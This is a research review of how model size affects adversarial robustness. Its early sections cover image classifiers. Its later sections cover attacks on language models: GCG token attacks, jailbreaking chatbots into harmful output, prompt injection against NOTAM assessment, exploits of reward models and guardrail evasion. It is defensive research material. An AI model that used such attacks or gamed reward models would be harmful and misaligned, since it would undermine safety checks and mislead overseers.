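Standard adversarial training is the case λ = 1. A popular variant, TRADES, replaces the second term with a measure of how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities. In both, λ sets the strength of a penalty on instability, and this penalty is a form of regularisation.

The networks were 34-layer WideResNets, trained with TRADES at three widths and six values of λ and attacked with 20 steps of PGD. For each width, the table gives results at λ = 6, the value earlier work had used, and then at the best λ. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

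| Width factor | λ | Clean | Stable | Robust | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 64% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 64% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 65% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 68% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 69% |

At λ = 6, wider networks have higher clean accuracy but lower stability. Increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 barely raises clean accuracy and slightly lowers robust accuracy. Tripling λ to 18 for the widest network restores the lost stability and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points, but lowers clean accuracy by 2.7 points. The same increase in λ lowers the narrowest network's robust accuracy.

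The fall in stability is weaker evidence of vulnerability than it appears, because stability includes wrong predictions that don't change. At λ = 6, the narrowest network misclassifies 23.7% of clean images, and about nine in ten of those mistakes are stable. An attack designed to raise the loss on the correct label can generally do so without changing a prediction that is already wrong. The widest network makes fewer mistakes, so it has fewer stable ones. The share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack is no lower in the widest network than in the narrowest.

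With standard adversarial training, however, a smaller share of the wide networks' correct classifications stay correct under attack. At λ = 1, that share falls from 62% at width 1 to 59% at width 5 and 58.5% at width 10, which matches the figures from Mądry and colleagues.

Whether widening a network at a fixed λ lowers its robust accuracy also depends on the attack. Wu and colleagues tested the TRADES networks with three attacks besides PGD, including one that searches for the smallest successful change and one that uses no gradients. At λ = 6, the network with width 10 had slightly lower robust accuracy than the one with width 5 under PGD, but 0.5 to 0.9 points higher under the other three attacks. The same reversal occurs on CIFAR-100.

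Their practical advice has better support. Raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under all four attacks, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, and reduced the narrowest network's accuracy under all four. The pattern was weaker in DenseNet, a different architecture, whose wide version did best at λ = 12 and lost accuracy at 18.

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. For very wide ReLU networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, they prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H is the number of layers. Quadrupling the width doubles this bound. Because it is an upper limit, it allows for steeper gradients in wider networks but does not prove that they occur. Their measurements during TRADES training are better evidence, since the largest input gradients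 along the attack's path were generally larger in wider networks.

### Choosing the penalty from a narrow network

Finding the best λ for a wide network by trial and error takes a lot of compute. Six runs at width 10 took 192 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues noticed that the best λ changes with width, but that the ratio of the two loss terms at the best λ stays roughly the same. Their method, width adjusted regularisation, measures this ratio on a narrow network, then adjusts λ to reproduce it while training the wide network.

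Let ζ be the ratio of the clean loss to the instability term in the well-tuned narrow network. At each training step, the wide network's λ changes according to

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (ζ − clean loss / instability term)

with a minimum of zero. In their example, ζ is 30. If the wide network has a clean loss of 0.6 and an instability term of 0.03, its ratio is only 20, which means that it is too unstable for its accuracy. The rule then raises λ by 1. If the ratio goes above 30, λ falls.

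| Width factor | Method | Final λ | Robust accuracy (PGD) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reuse λ from a narrow network | 6 | 54.45% | 38 |
| 5 | Try six values | 12 | 55.61% | 120 |
| 5 | Width adjusted | 14.37 | 55.62% | 38 |
| 10 | Reuse λ from a narrow network | 6 | 54.18% | 50 |
| 10 | Try six values | 18 | 56.43% | 192 |
| 10 | Width adjusted | 16.43 | 56.46% | 50 |

The rule matches the accuracy of a manual search with about a quarter of the computation for the widest network. The differences in accuracy between the two methods are smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs at one setting. Under AutoAttack, the widest network reached 54.7%, compared with 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same size. With extra unlabelled training images, a 28-layer network reached 60.0% at width 10 and 61.8% at width 20, so width still helped when the penalty rose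 with it.

### Depth against width

A network can also grow by adding layers. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained more than 150 robust models and compared adding layers with widening them, using roughly equal compute. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so adding layers can increase capacity with less computation. A WideResNet with 46 layers and a width factor of 15 (WRN-46-15) takes about as long to train as one with 28 layers and a width factor of 20 (WRN-28-20). The deeper network's robust accuracy was 0.96 percentage points higher when both were trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points higher with extra unlabelled images.

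Gowal and colleagues ran their baseline network ten times and found a standard deviation of about 0.25 points, so the first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second is less certain. One pair of networks is not enough to determine the best shape, and they say only that deeper models can do better for the same number of parameters.

The gains from size were modest compared with those from other changes. A WRN-34-20, with 186 million parameters, beat a WRN-28-10, with 36 million, by 2.1 points when both were trained the same way. Averaging the smaller network's weights during training added 1.4 points without adding any parameters. Training it with 500,000 extra unlabelled images added 7.6 points.

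Several later studies use the 267-million-parameter WRN-70-16, so their results show how much robustness can vary between networks of the same size. All figures are for AutoAttack.

| Training data for the WRN-70-16 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 57.2% |
| With synthetic images (2021) | 63.6% |
| With real unlabelled images (2020) | 65.9% |
| With better synthetic images (2023) | 70.7% |

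The training methods also differed somewhat between rows, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to data. Even so, the same network improved by 13.5 points, several times the gain from the fivefold increase in parameters.

Gowal and colleagues also warn against weak tests of large models. One WRN-70-16 trained with MART, a variant of TRADES, had a robust accuracy of 71.1% under 20 steps of PGD but 60.6% under their stronger set of attacks. That 10.5-point overestimate is larger than most reported differences between network sizes.

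### Returns from more computing power

Since larger networks also cost more to train, researchers began to ask how much robustness each increase in computing power buys. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets with between 36 and 266 million parameters, varying the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of a million synthetic images. They then took the best model at each level of computing cost and fitted the curve

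robust accuracy = C × (training operations)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times as much compute. This estimate is extremely uncertain because the published exponent has only two decimal places. An exponent of 0.015 would make the factor about 30,000, and an exponent of 0.005 would make it about 25 trillion.

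The curve also describes only the training recipes that Debenedetti and colleagues tried. In the same year, other researchers passed 70% with a WRN-70-16, mainly by using better synthetic data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra data improved robustness more for the same amount of computing, and that model size mattered more when synthetic images were used. Without those images, the choice of loss and weight averaging made more difference.

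They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. A published model had reached 63.6%, but their version, with the same architecture and settings, reached 59.9%. If two careful attempts at the same model can differ by 3.7 points, comparing two sizes from different papers gives little evidence about the effect of size.

### Model size for a given budget

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. Their main formula for the test loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, is

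loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the effect of having too small a model, the second is the effect of having too little data, and E is what remains when model size and data are both unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, which the researchers measured with a standard score called FID. A lower FID is better, and zero would mean that the synthetic images match real ones on that measure.

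The formula shows why increasing network size alone stops helping. As N grows, the first term approaches zero but the other two don't change, so with a fixed training set the loss approaches B/D^b + E.

Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more images. The loss is lowest when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

At that point, a 1% increase in parameters would reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in images. Solving for the best model size gives

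best N ∝ (computing budget)^(b/(a+b))

For good synthetic data, the fitted optimal number of parameters grows as the budget to the power 0.48, and the optimal number of images grows as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the budget, a designer should therefore use about 3.0 times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many images. For the worst generator, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for images. More of the budget should go to the model in this case because extra images of poor quality help less.

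By this standard, the WRN-70-16 that held the record in 2023 was too large for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing power to train a WRN-82-8 on more images. This network has 79 million parameters, less than a third as many, and reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the larger network. The result is better evidence than the fitted curve alone because it tests a prediction on a newly trained model. It also shows that a smaller model can be more robust than a larger one for reasons unrelated to the complexity of the decision boundary.

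The exact size matters little near the best value. A model half the best size needs only about 10% more training to reach the same loss, and it takes less compute to run.

With a larger budget, they trained a WRN-94-16 on 500 million images. It reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time, and 93.7% on clean images. If it has as many weights per layer as their other networks of that width, it has about 365 million parameters. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores about 44%.

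### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. Getting close to that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model used.

To see whether the remaining 10% might be impossible for anyone to classify, three of the researchers looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%. Some of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class, because an attack could blur a horse beyond recognition or add features of another animal so clearly that people and the network made the same mistake. Using their own answers and GPT-4's, the researchers classed 727 images as invalid. Without these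 images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.5%.

The agreement between the two figures of about 90% is suggestive but not strong evidence. The human figure comes from three members of the research team, and the attack targeted the network, not them. They also made mistakes on the clean versions of these small, blurry photographs, so the attack didn't cause all their errors. The predicted ceiling comes from extending a curve across nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes the same family of networks and training method throughout. A better architecture could change E as well as the other terms.

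The invalid images, in which the perturbation changes what the image shows, also complicate comparisons of network size, because a network that keeps the original label isn't behaving better than one that changes it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, these images may account for a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve, and it would then be unclear what a larger network gains by removing those errors.

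### Model size and ordinary image changes

Large networks trained without adversarial examples often classify images correctly despite noise, blur or partly hidden objects. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 published models on ImageNet photographs. They measured attack success as the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassified after a change. On average, attack success fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images.

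That is a much steeper improvement with size than the CIFAR-10 studies found, but none of these "attacks" is optimised to fool a particular model. The average covers six categories: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, altered objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same objects. A large model could therefore do very well in all six and still fail on almost every image under an optimised attack.

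Even for these milder changes, size may not be the only cause of the greater robustness. The larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), and the 36 models also differ in architecture and training method. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had an average attack success rate of 10.3%. It learned from a carefully selected set of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data came close to it but did no better. Within the DINOv2 family, larger versions were more robust, which is cleaner evidence for an effect of size than the trend across all 36 models.

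## Model size in text classifiers and reward models

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually become modestly more robust when they are made larger. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and the effect of size is harder to isolate.

### How attacks on text differ

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can add, delete or replace tokens but can't change one by a tiny amount, so the perturbation budget limits the number of changed tokens rather than the norm of the perturbation. Computing power also limits the attacker, who can try only a minute fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token suffixes possible with a vocabulary of 50,000.

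Gradients help narrow the search. The model converts each token into a vector, and the gradient with respect to that vector estimates how much a different token would raise the loss. The estimate is rough because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token changes the vector a lot. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used white-box attack, therefore uses gradients only to shortlist replacements. It runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one that gives the highest loss, and repeats.

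Limiting an attack to a few tokens doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its meaning, so researchers have to check that their attacks don't do this.

Larger language models often differ from smaller ones in their pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general text. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied two model families in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens, so they differ only in size and the computing power that goes with it. The researchers estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion.

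### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues built classifiers from Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers had 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia classifiers performed six tasks: detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and finding the longer of two words. The Qwen2.5 classifiers performed the first four. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the input correctly before the attack.

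On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Model size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

GCG ran for only ten steps on reviews and spam, and for two on some other tasks. A low success rate therefore shows that the attack was slow, not that adversarial examples were absent. With more computing power, success rose smoothly at every size, roughly according to

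log₁₀(success / failure) = a × log₁₀(attack compute) + b

If the slope a is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, ten times as much attack compute raises that to about 9%. Larger models usually had a smaller slope when attack compute was measured as a fraction of pretraining compute. Exceptions included BEAST, a gradient-free attack, on the spam task.

In a separate test of whether Qwen2.5 chatbots would refuse harmful requests, robustness rose steadily with size. But these chatbots had already received safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

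### Size with adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the clean data. Five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing power in total, because each round used more. Models that started out more robust remained more robust, but the gap did not widen.

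Size made a clearer difference when the attack differed from the one used in training. The researchers had trained the models against tokens added at the end of the text. When the attacker instead inserted tokens 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No size reliably withstood tokens placed at the beginning, so size helped only against attacks fairly close to those used in training.

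### Attack compute against defence compute

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At each model size, the relationship was roughly

attack compute needed ∝ (training compute)ˢ

with s below 1. If s were 0.5, doubling the training compute would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more than 2% of the time. In this sense attackers had the advantage at every size, and they gained even more when they used a kind of attack that was absent from training.

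Larger models did better at equal training compute because attacking them took more compute. Howe and colleagues infer that, if this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack.

Part of the trend is automatic, because every attack step requires running the model. If a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds and attack steps, training and attacking it each take ten times as much compute. With s = 0.5, the larger model would then take 3.2 times as much compute to attack at equal training compute, although neither side has gained on the other. For defenders to gain, larger models must require more attack steps relative to the training they receive. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models required more steps, but the Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers at every size.

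The comparison is also between the compute needed to attack one input and the compute the defender uses once for training. It therefore shows how the balance changes with scale, but not which side currently uses less compute.

### Reward models at three sizes

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers train the chatbot to raise that score. Like an attacker, the chatbot can then find poor responses that score well.

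*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on 26 million pairs of responses, apparently without adversarial training. One response in each pair was marked as preferred. Most of the attacks edited a rejected response for up to 512 steps, stopping if it outscored the preferred one. Sentence injection instead inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeded if that response's score rose at all. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

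| Parameters | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Sentence injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

The 3-billion-parameter model was the most robust to all three kinds of edit, and the largest model was the most vulnerable to sentence injection. With 300 edited responses per attack, the 3-billion-parameter model's lead on the first two kinds of edit is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of responses. But there was only one model of each size, and the largest came from a different Llama generation, so the results don't establish that 3 billion parameters is a good size in general.

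Regularisation had a larger effect than size. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3-billion-parameter reward model and penalised it whenever an edit raised a response's score. For character and word edits, the strongest penalty cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 29.7% without reducing the model's average accuracy. Training against one kind of attack didn't always protect against another. Training against gradient-guided swaps at medium strength lowered the success rate of sentence injection only from 2.33% to 2.04%, whereas training on injected sentences lowered it to 0.03%.

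These comparisons also depend on how thoroughly the attacker searches for adversarial examples. In a test on a model that ranks search results, adversarial training seemed to hold attack success to 9.3%, but a wider and longer search by the attacker raised it to 78.0%.

*HARVE* (2026) also found that a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones at preferring good responses to responses designed to exploit it. The models came from different families, though, so differences in training may explain the result.

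### Other comparisons within a family

The effect of size depends heavily on the attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters produce harmful responses. The success rate of a gradient-based attack within ten steps fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest. The success rate of an attack using ready-made templates, which takes much less compute, fell only from 99% to 94%.

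The compute needed for a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for the gradient-based attack and 2.8-fold for the templates. The 20-fold rise is not much more than the 14-fold increase in parameters, so most of it probably comes from each step needing more compute.

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) reports that model size had almost no effect on how often injected text misled models assessing notices to pilots. The attack succeeded 57.1% of the time against the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss and 56.7% of the time against the 120-billion-parameter version. Each rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

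In other tests, the larger model did worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested classifiers that screen out harmful requests. ShieldGemma's accuracy was 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and LlamaGuard-3's was 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. These figures combine harmful and harmless prompts from a fixed list, so they partly reflect how readily each model blocks a request. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), smaller models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family when an attack replaced words in exam questions.

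*AgentRobustBench* (2026) tests models that use software tools under disturbances not optimised to fool them. When the disturbance affected how the environment responded to the model's actions, performance fell by 29.3% for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and by 37.7% for Qwen3 with 32 billion. In another model family based on Qwen3, the largest model's performance fell the least.

### A theory in which capacity helps

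In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue in *Bigger Is Safer* that in-context learning becomes more robust as capacity grows. They measure capacity by the dimension m of each attention head, meaning the number of coordinates it works with.

The model is much simpler than a real language model. It has one layer of linear attention, and every task is a linear rule, y = β·x plus noise, with d inputs. The prompt contains N solved examples and a new input. Earlier work had shown that the best such model makes exactly the same predictions as ridge regression on the N examples.

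The attacker changes the distribution of tasks, not the individual tokens. The budget ρ limits the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The worst average loss is then at most

ordinary loss + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

Zhang and colleagues conclude that if the loss may rise by only a fixed amount, the tolerable ρ grows like √m, so quadrupling m would double it.

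The derivation has a gap at the crucial point. Neither the ridge prediction nor the derived limit on its slope depends on m. The factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how the slope scales with m.

The √m growth also can't continue indefinitely under the paper's bound, because the third term doesn't shrink as m grows. The paper sets C₂ to ½, so with 16 examples and a permitted rise of 0.1, the bound can't guarantee safety beyond ρ = 0.89, however large m is.

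In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable ρ grew like m^0.45, close to the prediction. The researchers also tested 21 real language models by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. They call the test qualitative because it doesn't match the attack in the theory.

With eight examples, that share rose from 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion. The head dimension doubles between the first two models, which should raise the share by 41%, but the share rose by 16%. The second and third models have the same head dimension, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the second increase to extra layers. But in the Cerebras-GPT family, a 24-layer model tolerated fewer flipped labels than a 12-layer one with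 the same head dimension.

The theory is also a poor fit when more than half of the labels are wrong, because ridge regression then learns the reversed rule. A model that still answers correctly is probably relying on what it learned in training and ignoring the examples.

### Features that share dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, suggest why adding capacity might not remove adversarial examples. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activation space. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. If the layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

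Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. Measuring feature j along its own direction gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose ten of them each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An ordinary input might activate one at full strength, adding 0.1 to the measurement. An attacker who activates all ten adds 1, as much as feature j itself would at full strength.

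Stevinson and colleagues attacked small networks for which they could calculate the correct label after any change to the input. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. As they added classes without enlarging the layer, robust accuracy fell steadily.

The important quantity in this account is the ratio of features to dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, or about 31 tokens per dimension. Doubling the width would still leave about 16, and a larger model might use the extra dimensions to represent more features.

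A network may also leave many of its dimensions almost unused. In an image classifier with 384 dimensions, 29 were needed to capture 95% of the variation when weight decay was 0.1, but only 6 when it was raised to 2.0. The increase in weight decay also raised the correlation between the attacks' effects on the class scores and the overlaps between features from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues infer that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerabilities. The correlation shows which weakness the attacks exploited, but it does not show that the networks became easier to fool. In the earlier weight decay experiments, robustness mostly improved or stayed the same.

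They claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, so a network without it could still be vulnerable. They tested only small artificial networks and image classifiers. Their main measurements use class directions, which they can read from the final layer. Testing the account inside a language model would first require finding features that have no known labels.
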